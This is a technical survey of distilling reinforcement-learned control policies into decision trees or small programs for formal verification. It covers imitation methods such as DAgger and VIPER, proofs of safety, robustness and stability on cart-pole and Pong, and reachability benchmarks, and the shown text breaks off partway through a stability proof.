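# Distilling learned control policies into small or interpretable forms that can be verified

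## What it means to distil a controller so that it can be verified

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a physical system into commands for its motors, valves or other actuators. Engineers traditionally wrote these rules as short formulas that they could analyse on paper. In reinforcement learning, the rule is instead a neural network. A program tries out actions, usually in simulation, and adjusts the network's weights until it earns a high numerical reward. The resulting network often performs very well, but engineers cannot tell from its weights what the machine will do in situations they did not test.

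Distillation is one response to this. An engineer keeps the trained network as a teacher and trains a simpler controller, the student, to imitate it. The student might be a decision tree, a short program, a polynomial or a much smaller network. The engineer then uses a computer to try to prove properties of the student that would be too hard to prove of the teacher. In this field, verification means a mathematical proof that a property holds for every state, or every starting state, in a given set, which no number of test runs can show. Reinforcement learning researchers use "policy" to mean what control engineers call a "controller".

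### Cart-pole

A small system that turns up throughout this literature is cart-pole: a pole stands on a hinge on top of a cart, and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. Four numbers describe its state: the cart's position x and velocity v, and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω. The cart and pole are the plant, and so is any set of equations that stands in for them in a proof. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, the record of a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, use these equations, where u is the controller's output:

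dx/dt = v  dv/dt = a·u

dθ/dt = ω  dω/dt = (m·l·(g·sin θ − a·u·cos θ) − μ·ω) / I

The pole has length l = 0.41 m, mass m = 80 g and moment of inertia I. The other symbols are a, which sets how hard the cart accelerates, g for gravity and μ for friction in the hinge. The term g·sin θ makes the pole hard to control because the further the pole leans, the faster it falls.

The controller π maps the whole state s to an action, and the plant f maps the state and action to the state one time step later. Each step therefore takes s to F(s) = f(s, π(s)). The closed loop is F applied repeatedly to its own output.

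The usual measure of performance is the return, the total reward over one episode. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained a network with a single hidden layer that achieved the maximum return of 200 on a version of cart-pole. They then distilled it into a decision tree with three nodes, which also scored 200. The tree's entire policy is to push the cart one way if a certain measurement is below a threshold and the other way otherwise.

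### The properties people try to prove

A perfect return on a hundred episodes is evidence only of how the controller behaved in those episodes. The properties one would like to prove vary with the application, but most of the work concerns just a few.

The simplest property to verify is safety over a finite horizon, which means that from every start in a given set, the system stays out of an unsafe region for a given number of steps. For the three-node tree, Bastani and colleagues took all starts with each of the four state variables within 0.05 of zero and asked whether the pole could lean past a set angle in the first ten steps. They searched for a violation with Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical formulas over numbers. In 1.5 seconds, Z3 proved that none exists. Proving safety without a time limit requires something like a barrier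 function, which is positive for states inside the safe set and zero on its edge. If the closed loop can be shown never to carry a state across that edge, the system stays safe forever.

Often the machine must also reach a goal. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes "reach-avoid" specifications, which require the machine to eventually enter region A and never touch region B. The navigation benchmark in the ARCH competition is a clear example. A simulated robot starts near the point (3, 3) and must be within half a unit of the origin in each coordinate after six seconds. A square obstacle, spanning 1 to 2 in both coordinates, sits on the straight line between the start and the origin.

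A closed loop is stable if it settles at its target from every start in some surrounding set, and the full set of such starts is its region of attraction. The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which behaves like energy in that it is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that a computer can check. Given a box around the target, a level ρ and a rate κ between 0 and 1, the computer checks that every state s in the box with V(s) < ρ satisfies two conditions: F(s) is still in the box, and V(F(s)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(s). If both hold, V shrinks by at least a fixed fraction each step, so every trajectory that starts in the box with V below ρ stays there and converges to the target. Without the first condition, a trajectory could leave the region where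 the inequality was checked.

A controller can earn the full reward without being stable. On a variant of cart-pole where the cart did not have to travel, Bastani and colleagues again distilled a tree with a return of 200, but found that neither the tree nor its teacher was stable. The reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height, so a pole that rocked back and forth forever without falling would earn all of it. They got a stable student by using a different teacher, a classical controller computed from the system's equations. For that student they proved a region of attraction that includes every state with all four variables within 0.03 of zero, where the pole is nearly upright and leans by less than two degrees.

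Robustness is a more modest property. A policy is ε-robust at a state s₀ if it picks the same action at every state within ε of s₀, so that a small measurement error cannot change the decision. Much of its appeal is that checking it requires no model of the plant. Bastani and colleagues computed ε for a 769-node tree that plays the video game Pong in under three seconds per state. Reluplex, a verifier for neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds for a Pong-playing network on four of the same five states, and ran for an hour on the fifth without producing an answer. But a robust policy can still choose bad actions. For example, a cart-pole controller that always pushes left is robust at every state but fails to keep the pole upright.

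### Why the loop is harder than the network

Robustness is an open-loop property because it concerns a single pass through the controller. A separate competition, VNN-COMP, covers such properties, which are already hard to check because verifying a neural network is NP-complete. Closed-loop properties are harder because they also involve the plant and, more difficult still, repeated passes through the controller and plant.

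Verification tools usually track sets of states instead of single states. A tool takes the set of possible starting states, works out which actions the controller might choose there, and applies the plant's dynamics to both to get the reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in after one step. Computing this set exactly is generally infeasible, so the tool computes an over-approximation, a somewhat larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set doesn't overlap the unsafe region, the system is safe at that step. But the tool has to start the next step from the larger set, so it carries the extra states forward.

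A toy calculation shows how fast this goes wrong. Suppose the loop only rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees per step, and the tool stores every set as an upright box. The starting states form an upright square. After one step the true set is the same square standing on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. The tool then rotates that box and encloses it in another, so the width grows by a factor of √2 at each step. After ten steps the true set is an upright square of the original size, but the computed one is 32 times as wide. Specialists call this the wrapping effect, and Manganaris and colleagues attribute to it the rapidly compounding errors of the early tools that simply alternated a network analyser with a plant analyser.

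Two methods can reduce this problem. The first is symbolic reachability, which tracks how later states depend on the starting state. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) and *Closing the Loop* (2026) both contrast it with concrete reachability, which starts from a new set at each step. The symbolic version in *Closing the Loop* carries linear bounds across the steps. This keeps correlations that are lost when each step starts from a new box, although the bounds gain another error term each time. The second method is to split the starting set into small pieces and follow each separately. In the 2026 competition, CROWN-Reach verified a twelve-variable quadrotor this way, with 1,024 pieces and nearly an hour of computing.

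Sometimes verification fails despite all of this. One benchmark has a spacecraft docking with another, with four state variables and a linear plant. The simulations look stable, but the reachable set computed by the tool CORA "explodes over time", and no tool verified the benchmark as posed. Sasaki and colleagues, who report this, attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit in the specification. Cart-pole is also hard to verify. The competition requires the cart and pole to settle to within 0.001 of their targets between the eighth and tenth seconds, with a control step of 0.02 seconds, so errors can accumulate over about 500 steps. CORA verified this only with the starting box shrunk to 40% of its width in each dimension, which leaves under 3% of the volume. "Verified cart-pole" can refer to this property or to the far less demanding ten-step one that Z3 proved for the three-node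 tree.

Four tools took part in 2026, on twelve benchmarks. No controller had more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or twelve inputs. The benchmarks were the same as in the previous year's *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025). What the returning tools could and could not verify barely changed, and the main progress was in speed. How hard a controller is to verify depends on its training as well as its size. The navigation benchmark has two networks of identical architecture, and CORA needed 412 seconds for the one with ordinary training and about two seconds for the one trained on whole sets of states.

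Lyapunov and barrier conditions avoid the accumulation because they concern only one step from each state in a region, but someone must first find the function V. These conditions suit α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, which bounds a function over tens of thousands of small boxes at once on a graphics processor. Manganaris and colleagues still conclude that many current tools can handle only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks, while the best robot policies are increasingly transformers and diffusion models.

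### What every such proof assumes

A proof about a closed loop is a proof about f, the equations used to model the plant. For the safety proof, Bastani and colleagues replaced the cart-pole equations with a linear approximation, which is good while the pole is nearly upright. For the stability proof, they used a degree-5 polynomial approximation. They acknowledge both approximations, and the error could in principle be reduced, but strictly speaking the theorems are about systems that closely resemble cart-pole.

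Seemingly minor modelling details, such as timing, can determine whether a controller meets its specification. In the ARCH competition's single-pendulum benchmark, the controller reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its command between readings. Three tools proved that the pendulum meets its specification. The fourth, immrax, cannot model the holding, so it treats the network as if it acted continuously. Under that assumption, a simulated run misses the deadline, so the same network violates the specification.

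The model can include some uncertainty about the system. Li and colleagues give a Lyapunov condition that tolerates an unknown disturbance at each step, provided that it stays below a stated bound. The proof then assumes a bound on the error instead of exact equations, which is easier to defend but still has to be justified outside the proof. Methods that propagate sets also tend to need accurate, deterministic models in particular formats, which Manganaris and colleagues give as one reason why most of these methods' successes are in small simulated systems.

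### Two uses for a student

Distillation changes the policy π but not the plant. A decision tree cuts the state space into finitely many boxes, with a single action or a single linear formula in each. If the plant is also linear or piecewise linear, the closed loop becomes a finite list of linear cases, which solvers handle well. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) likewise says that when a controller is defined over a finite partition of its inputs, the reachability tool avoids much of the work of bounding a network's internal activations over continuous regions, and the analysis scales significantly better.

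Bastani and colleagues take from earlier work on compressing image and speech models the hope that deep networks perform better because they are easier to train, not because they can represent more. If so, a simple controller that matches the network may well exist, and the teacher is a means of finding it. The teacher labels states with the actions it would take and the student learns from the labels, although the choice of which states to label matters a great deal.

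The student can be used in two ways. One is to deploy it in place of the teacher, so that its outputs drive the actuators. The proof then applies to the controller that runs, so safety does not depend on how faithfully the student copied the teacher. However, the student may collect a lower return than the teacher.

The other option is to leave the teacher running and use the student only for analysis, as a surrogate. This loses no performance but leaves a gap in the proof, because the theorem is about the student while the teacher controls the system. High fidelity, meaning that the two agree in a large share of states, helps less than one might expect. Suppose they agree 99% of the time and the disagreements fall independently. Over the 500 control steps of the competition's cart-pole task, fewer than one run in a hundred would pass without a disagreement, and a single disagreement can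 send the teacher into states that the student would never have visited and that the proof may not cover. Closing the gap requires a bound on how far apart the two controllers' actions can be over the whole region of interest, and a proof about the student with enough margin to absorb that difference.

Bastani and colleagues distilled a neural network that plays a toy version of Pong into a 31-node decision tree. Both played perfectly in 50 test games. Using the solver Z3, they then found a flaw in the tree: when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillates and can miss. They added one node to fix this and used Z3 to prove, in under five seconds, that the repaired tree never loses. That is about as good a result as verification can offer if the tree is what plays, but it is worth very little if the original network plays instead. The network did not have this flaw, but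 Bastani and colleagues say they cannot know whether it has others.

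## Training the student on the states it will meet

The simplest way to train a student is to run the teacher, record each state and the action the teacher took there, and fit the student to those pairs. This method, called behaviour cloning, turns control into ordinary supervised learning, so any program that fits a tree or a network to labelled examples can do it. The weakness is that the recordings contain only states the teacher reached, and the student's own actions may lead it to others.

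On cart-pole, for example, a good teacher keeps the pole nearly upright, so the recordings include almost no states with a strong lean. A student that pushes a little late lets the pole lean further than it ever did under the teacher. The student has no examples of that situation, so its next push is more likely to be wrong, and the pole leans even further.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the episode's length. Suppose an episode lasts T steps, each step is worth at most 1, and the student disagrees with the teacher in a share ε of the states that the teacher visits. The chance that the student ever leaves the teacher's path is then at most Tε. The student loses nothing before it leaves and at most T afterwards, so the expected loss of return is at most T²ε. With 200 steps and 1% disagreement,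 this bound is 400, which is uninformative because the maximum return is only 200.

More recordings of the teacher don't necessarily improve the student. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) cloned a human player's steering in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. The student fell off about as often no matter how many laps they recorded, because the laps were much alike and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., their teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, and the cloned student often got stuck against one.

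### The DAgger loop

The same paper introduced DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which collects labels in the states that the student visits:

1. Run the teacher for some episodes and record its states and actions.
2. Fit a student to the data.
3. Run the student and record the states it visits.
4. Compute the action that the teacher would take in each of those states, and use it as the label. The student's own actions are thrown away.
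5. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and fit a new student to the whole set.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the student that did best in validation runs.

Step 4 is tedious when the teacher is a person, but a neural network needs only one evaluation per state, which makes DAgger a natural fit for distillation. Step 3 has a half-trained student control the plant, so it usually happens in simulation.

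Ross and colleagues added one lap of data per round on the kart track, and after 15 rounds their student never fell off. They also tried letting the teacher choose some actions in step 3, because early students waste time in states that better ones would never reach. In Super Mario Bros., halving the teacher's share of actions each round raised the average distance only from 2,980 to 3,030, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method for reducing compounding errors.

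DAgger's guarantee depends on the fitting method having "no regret", which means that over many rounds the students' average error approaches ε, the error of the best single student chosen in hindsight for all the rounds. Each student's error is measured in the states that student visited. At least one student must do as well as the average, so its error in its own states is close to ε. Behaviour cloning, by contrast, controls the error only in the teacher's states.

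### What a disagreement costs

A bound on disagreements becomes a bound on return once each disagreement has a price. Let V_t(s) be the return that the teacher would collect from state s between step t and the end of the episode. Let Q_t(s, a) be the return from taking action a in s and then handing control to the teacher. If the student π takes action π(s), the price is

ℓ_t(s) = V_t(s) − Q_t(s, π(s)).

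Bastani and colleagues prove that these prices, summed over the student's run, equal on average the return that the student loses relative to the teacher. Let R(s) be the reward in state s. By definition, Q_t(s_t, π(s_t)) is R(s_t) plus the expected value of V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}), where s_{t+1} is the state that the student reaches next. On average, then,

ℓ_t(s_t) = V_t(s_t) − V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − R(s_t).

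Adding this up from step 0 to step T − 1 cancels every V except the first and the last, and the last is zero because the episode is over. The result is V_0(s_0), the teacher's return, minus the total reward, which is the student's return. This identity is exact and holds for any student.

DAgger's performance bound follows from adding up what the student loses at each step by not acting as the teacher would. It loses nothing when the two controllers agree. Let u be the most performance that any single wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. Over T steps with a disagreement rate of ε, the student then loses at most about uTε. For example, if u is 5 and the student disagrees with the teacher on 1% of 200 steps, it loses at most about 10.

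The bound then depends on u. If the teacher can recover from any single mistake within a few steps, u stays constant as episodes get longer, and the loss grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake can end the episode, u is roughly T and the bound is back to T²ε. Cart-pole is an example of the second case when a fallen pole ends the episode. A wrong push hardly matters while the pole is upright, but u is set by the worst state, where the pole has tilted almost too far to recover and a wrong push loses all the remaining reward.

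### Why small students are a special case

More recent theory has weakened the general case against cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the student according to how little probability it gave to the teacher's action. With n recorded runs of a deterministic teacher, a maximum return of R and a finite set Π of candidate students, the lost return is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

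8R·log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The episode length appears only through R. They also proved that no interactive method can improve on this in general without further assumptions about Π. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not increase the loss once they had normalised the rewards.

But this result assumes that Π contains the teacher, which is almost never true in distillation for verification, because the small tree is chosen for being simpler than the network. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study this situation in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*. A student that cannot copy the teacher everywhere has to make some mistakes, and they argue that only interaction with the environment can show which mistakes hurt performance most.

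Interaction alone may not be enough either. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) trained students of various widths to imitate a network 64 units wide. Their method, OVI, queries the teacher in the student's states, as DAgger does, but trains the student to achieve a return that holds up under every plausible value function instead of matching each action. OVI outperformed cloning, DAgger and a value-based method that used only recordings. Its advantage was largest when the student was much smaller than the teacher, which seems the more relevant case for distilling a controller into something small enough to verify.

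### Weighting states by what is at stake

DAgger treats all disagreements between student and teacher alike. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a car near a cliff. If the teacher goes straight once the car is over the edge, a student that drives off the cliff immediately will agree with the teacher from then on and may look like an excellent imitator.

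Q-DAgger, which Bastani and colleagues propose, uses the teacher's Q-function to avoid this. Minimising the price ℓ directly is difficult because it is generally not convex in the student's parameters. They replace it with an upper bound, in which each disagreement counts in proportion to the weight

w_t(s) = V_t(s) − min_a Q_t(s, a),

the cost of the worst possible action in that state. The rest of the loop is the same as in DAgger, and a convex stand-in for the count of disagreements makes the fitting tractable. The loss of return is now at most about Tε_w, where ε_w is the average weighted disagreement of the best student in hindsight.

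The formula no longer includes u because the weights now account for how much a mistake matters in each state. With 200 steps and 1% disagreement again, if a mistake in some states can lower the total reward by 200, DAgger's bound is 400 wherever the disagreements occur. If they all occur in states where the worst action lowers the total reward by at most 5, Q-DAgger's bound is at most 10.

The two bounds help explain which errors matter, but they are not much use as certificates. With a few runs per round, both proofs require on the order of u²T² rounds, which is about a million for u = 5 and T = 200. Ross and colleagues expect that a finer analysis would need fewer, and their experiments used 20.

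### A chain where the more faithful student scores nothing

Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which counting disagreements picks the wrong student. With T = 30 and their parameter α set to 0.5, the example has 19 states in a row, numbered −9 to 9. The controller starts at state 0 and can move left or right. From state −8, it can also move down to a reward of 30. State 9 has a reward of 29.5, and all other states have a reward of 0. The episode ends when the controller reaches either reward, moves left from −9, or tries an unavailable action.

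The teacher moves left eight times and then down, for the optimal return of 30. One student always moves left. It matches the teacher until state −8, where it should move down, but it continues left to −9, runs off the end of the chain and collects nothing. The other student always moves right. It disagrees with the teacher in every state from 0 to 8 and collects 29.5.

| | Always left | Always right |
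|---|---|---|
| Steps before the episode ends | 10 | 10 |
| Disagreements with the teacher | 1 | 9 |
| Fidelity over those steps | 90% | 10% |
| Summed price, V − Q(student's action) | 30 | 0.5 |
| Return | 0 | 29.5 |

Moving right from any of states 0 to 7 loses no reward, because a teacher taking over at the next step would still have time to turn around and reach the prize. Moving right from state 8 loses 0.5, because it commits the controller to the smaller reward. The left-moving student's single mistake loses all 30.

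So two students can rank in opposite orders by fidelity and by return, and a longer chain widens the contrast. With T = 3,000, the left-moving student agrees with the teacher on 99.9% of its steps and still gets a return of zero. One can infer little about performance from a high fidelity score without also knowing where the student and teacher disagree.

The example also exposes a weakness in Q-DAgger. Bastani and colleagues' theorem about the chain ranks students by the loss from the actions they actually take, but the algorithm trains on the weight w, which measures the loss from the worst action in each state. In almost every state of the chain, some action is unavailable and ends the episode, so the worst action loses 30. The weighted disagreements then total 30 for the student that always moves left and 270 for the one that always moves right, which again ranks them in the wrong order.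 Computing w over available actions only would fix the order here, giving 30 and 0.5, but in general w may still be much larger than the loss from the student's own action.

Another difficulty is that Q values each action as if the teacher took over afterwards, when in fact the student carries on. Ross and Bagnell (2014) give the example of two roads to a goal, a short one with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safe one. The teacher can drive the short road, so its Q-function gives a higher value to turning onto it. If no available student can stay on that road, training on the teacher's values may still produce one that takes it and falls off, even though some students could have driven the long road safely. The exact identity still holds for each student's own run. The problem comes from the pooled data, in which the safe turn counts as a mistake and the later falls count against every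 student.

### Greedily grown trees have no guarantee

Both bounds require a no-regret fitting method, which usually relies on a convex loss, and decision trees don't have one. Bastani and colleagues say that no online learning algorithm for trees has the properties that DAgger's proof needs. VIPER, their version of Q-DAgger for trees, therefore uses CART, a standard program that grows a tree greedily, one split at a time. Instead of changing CART's loss, VIPER draws training examples with probability proportional to w. This approach is a heuristic, and neither bound covers the trees it produces.

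Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, note that greedy tree learners can do arbitrarily badly even on ordinary classification. They also find that imitation makes size-limited trees place splits in parts of the state space that the finished policy never reaches. Trees trained this way have no guarantee on return, but a later proof about the tree doesn't need one. The same applies to searches for short programs that use this loop.

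### Continuous actions

When the action is a number, such as a force or a steering angle, counting disagreements is not useful because the student will almost never output exactly the teacher's number. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which n examples suffice to learn a function to within about 1/n, yet the expected share of exact matches is zero. The student instead has to minimise the distance between its action and the teacher's. Ross and colleagues did this for the kart by fitting the steering angle with linear regression, and the DAgger loop needed no other change.

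A Lipschitz constant L now replaces u. It limits how much a unit change in one action can change the return that follows. The lost return is at most L times the total distance between the student's and the teacher's actions. The bound for DAgger uses the distance along the student's runs and the L of the teacher's Q-function. The bound for cloning uses the distance along the teacher's runs and the student's Q-function, whose L may be very large.

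Simchowitz and colleagues prove that cloning can fail badly even when the plant is stable both with no control and under the teacher. On the plants they construct, any smooth, deterministic student trained only on recordings can suffer an error that grows by a factor of 1.05 per step, or about 17,000 over 200 steps, up to a cap. The construction relies on the dynamics being unknown. Verifying the closed loop requires a model of the plant anyway, so a designer could in principle consider only students that stabilise it, which avoids the exponential growth. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that this search may be computationally inefficient.

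Q-DAgger's weight is also less informative when actions are continuous. The minimum in w is then over every possible command, including full force in the wrong direction, which may be disastrous even in states where a small error would be harmless.

### Teachers without a Q-function

Some reinforcement learning methods train a Q-function directly, and Q-DAgger can use it unchanged. Actor-critic methods train a policy alongside a second network, the critic, that estimates returns. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which distils trees for several agents acting together, takes its weights from the critics.

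If a policy-gradient method produces only a network that assigns a probability to each action, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of that probability as Q. This follows maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where the policy is also rewarded for keeping its actions random. A state's weight is then the log of the teacher's highest action probability divided by its lowest. With two actions, a state where the teacher is split evenly gets weight 0, and a state where it prefers one action by 98% to 2% gets about 3.9. The weight reflects the teacher's confidence, and it is proportional to the difference in return only if the teacher is optimal for the maximum-entropy objective. Any other teacher can be confident about an unimportant choice, which gives that state too much weight.

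One can also estimate Q by experiment if the simulator reports rewards. AggreVaTe (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) runs the current student up to a random time, tries an action, and lets the teacher finish the episode. The reward collected from that point on is an estimate of Q for that state and action. This works for any teacher that can take over partway through a run, but each run yields only one training example, whereas DAgger gets one from every step.

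## Decision trees: extraction and proof

A decision tree is a controller made of yes-or-no questions. Each internal node compares one state variable with a threshold, and the answer determines which branch to follow. Each leaf at the bottom holds an action. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, print a complete tree for cart-pole with two questions and three leaves:

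1. If θ ≤ −0.014, push left.
2. Otherwise, if ω ≤ −0.201, push left.
3. Otherwise, push right.

The angle θ is in radians and negative when the pole leans left. The cart therefore moves left to get under a pole that leans left or is falling quickly that way, and moves right otherwise. The choice does not depend on the cart's position or velocity.

Because each question tests a single variable, each leaf covers a box in the state space, possibly unbounded on some sides. A proof can treat each box separately, as a plant with a fixed input. A tree with n nodes has (n + 1)/2 leaves, so the 769-node tree for Pong divides the state space into 385 boxes.

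### How VIPER grows a tree

VIPER follows the DAgger loop, but before fitting each tree with CART, it samples a training set from all the data collected so far, picking each state with probability proportional to its weight w. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of 10 episodes.

CART starts with all the sampled states in one group. It tries every variable and every useful threshold, and keeps the split that makes the labels within the two new groups most uniform. It then splits each group the same way until the group's labels agree or the tree reaches a size limit. Each leaf takes the most common label among its states. CART never revises an earlier split.

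For example, suppose the size limit forces one leaf to cover 100 recorded states. The teacher pushes right in 90 of them, each with weight 1, and left in the other 10, each with weight 20. Without weights, the leaf pushes right and agrees with the teacher 90% of the time. With weights, the 10 states make up 200 of the total weight of 290, or about 69% of the sample, so the leaf pushes left. It now disagrees with the teacher in 90 states, but the loss from each mistake is at most 1 instead of 20. If the tree has room for another split, the weights also make CART more likely to use it to separate those 10 states.

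### Tree sizes and returns

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's return | Teacher's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three returns are the maximum possible. Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous actions, is the only task where the tree did worse than its teacher, by about 4%. That tree is also by far the largest, and Bastani and colleagues report no proof about it.

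On Atari Pong, trees grown with ordinary DAgger, which counts all disagreements equally, needed 7,967 nodes for the perfect score of 21, about ten times as many as VIPER's. For a score of 20, DAgger's trees needed 3,459 nodes and VIPER's needed 127. VIPER's weighting therefore made the trees much smaller, at least on this game. Even with weighting, raising the score from 20 to 21 took six times as many nodes, a large increase if a proof has to examine every leaf.

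The Pong tree also has an easier input than its teacher, a network that acts on images of the screen. The tree receives seven numbers extracted from those images, such as the ball's position and velocity. Any proof about the tree does not cover the program that extracts those numbers.

A teacher may no longer be necessary. There was a good case for one in 2018, when Bastani and colleagues tried fitted Q-iteration, an older method that trains a tree by reinforcement learning, and it reached a return of only 104.3 on cart-pole after 200,000 episodes. Direct training has improved since then. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) verifies trees trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher, and describes such trees as competitive on several benchmarks. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) adds that a small tree can waste its limited capacity when it imitates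 a complex policy. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) also avoids imitation, by converting the network exactly into a "soft" tree, whose nodes weigh several variables together, so the leaves are no longer simple boxes.

Imitation becomes harder when several agents have to coordinate. Milani and colleagues first ran VIPER separately for each agent, with teacher networks controlling the others. A tree trained this way has only worked alongside networks, but in use its partners will be other small trees. Their second method, MAVIPER, grows all the trees together, one level at a time. It predicts what each agent's finished tree would do in a recorded state, and discards the state if too few of the trees would match their teachers. Milani and colleagues did not verify the resulting trees. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent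 Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq, 2026) does combine tree extraction for teams of robots with a probabilistic model checker.

### Robustness as a distance to another leaf

For a tree, the largest measurement error that cannot change the action at a state s₀ is the distance from s₀ to the nearest leaf with a different action. Distance here means the largest change in any single variable. Bastani and colleagues compute it by solving one linear program for each such leaf: minimise ε, subject to s passing every test on the path to the leaf and |s_i − s₀_i| ≤ ε for every variable i. (The paper prints "max" where it must mean "min", since ε could otherwise grow without limit.)

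One can also do this by hand, since each leaf is a box. The distance from s₀ to a leaf is the largest amount by which any variable falls outside the leaf's range, or zero if every variable is inside. The cart-pole tree above is a convenient example because it depends on only two variables.

At θ = 0.010 and ω = 0.050, the tree pushes right. To reach the first leaf, θ must fall to −0.014, a change of 0.024. To reach the second, ω must fall to −0.201, a change of 0.251. Both leaves push left, and the first is nearer, so no error smaller than 0.024 can change the action.

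At θ = −0.050 and ω = −0.300, the tree pushes left. Raising θ by just over 0.036 crosses the first threshold and moves the state to the second leaf, which also pushes left. The action changes only if θ rises by more than 0.036 and ω by more than 0.099. The distance is the larger of these two changes, 0.099.

These numbers mix radians with radians per second, so they are hard to interpret without knowing how large an error in each variable is realistic. Bastani and colleagues also tested five Pong states and found values of ε ranging from 0.5 to 2.8.

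Verifying the tree took under three seconds per state, while verifying a neural network with Reluplex took from 12 seconds to more than an hour. The tree's result was also more precise. Its ε was accurate to 0.00001, whereas four runs of Reluplex per state narrowed the network's ε only to within 0.1. The comparison used a separate network trained on the seven extracted numbers, not the tree's teacher, because Reluplex could not have handled a network that takes in whole images.

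Reluplex is also an old tool. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) list several successors, including Marabou, which extends Reluplex, and α,β-CROWN. They call checks of a single decision the most mature kind of verification for learned policies. The practical gap between trees and small networks on this property may therefore be much narrower than it was in 2018. In the worst case, however, the work of verifying a network can still grow exponentially with its units, while for a tree it grows in proportion to its leaves.

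### Proving that toy Pong never loses

In toy Pong, a ball bounces around a court 30 units wide and 20 high, and a paddle 8 units long guards the bottom edge. The ball's vertical speed is between 1 and 2 units per step. The state consists of five numbers, two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. The controller can move the paddle left or right, or keep it still.

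Proving that a policy never loses requires covering unlimited time, but a solver can only handle finitely many steps. Bastani and colleagues therefore use induction. They assume that the ball starts in the upper half of the court and prove that it always returns there within 40 steps, which is enough time for the slowest ball to travel the full height twice. A ball that gets past the paddle ends the game and never returns, so each return shows that the paddle did not miss, and the argument repeats from there.

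To prove the 40-step claim, they write the game as one large formula. It has a copy of the state for each step, s₀ to s₄₀. Both the tree and the bouncing ball are piecewise linear, so the state space divides into regions where the next state is a linear function of the current one. For each step and each region i, the formula includes a condition of the form

if s_{t−1} is in region i, then s_t = B_i·s_{t−1}.

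They add the conditions that s₀ is in the upper half and that no later state is, then use Z3 to check whether any values satisfy all the conditions at once. If none do, the claim is true. If some do, those values describe every step of a losing game.

For the 31-node tree, Z3 found such a game, the one in which the paddle oscillates near the edge of the screen. The added node fixed this by replacing a clearly bad action in one region with a safer one. Bastani and colleagues also found that they could leave the tree alone and lengthen the paddle from 8 units to 9. Z3 proved that no losing game remained in that case either.

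The second repair changes the plant instead of the controller, which is sometimes cheaper on a real machine too. However, both repairs required a person to look at the counterexample and understand what had gone wrong.

The method needs piecewise-linear equations for the plant. No equations were available for Atari Pong, so the paper proves only robustness there. The cart-pole equations contain sines and cosines, so the safety proof uses a linear approximation. It covers only ten steps because the system does not return to its starting set at any convenient point.

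### Proving stability with sums of squares

Stability requires a different kind of tree. The trees that Bastani and colleagues distilled from a reinforcement-learned network had to push the cart left or right with a fixed force on every step, so they could not hold the cart and pole at rest. The network had also been rewarded only for keeping the pole upright.

Each leaf of the tree that Bastani and colleagues proved stable computes a continuous action as a linear function of the state. The tree's teacher was an iterative linear quadratic regulator (iLQR). A linear quadratic regulator takes a linear model of the plant and a quadratic penalty on deviations and effort, and computes the linear feedback with the lowest total penalty. The iterative version handles a nonlinear plant by predicting a trajectory, linearising the equations along it, and repeating. Bastani and colleagues looked 50 steps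 ahead and used three iterations. Near the target they switched to a single precomputed regulator, because iLQR can be slow. VIPER distilled this teacher into a three-node tree that achieved the full return of 200.

So the stability result shows that one can distil a classical controller into a tree and keep its stability. The result does not involve deep reinforcement learning. The teacher required a model of the plant, but any proof of stability requires one too.

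The proof has three steps:

1. Take the leaf that contains the target state. In this leaf the action is a linear function of s, and the closed loop becomes ds/dt = g(s).
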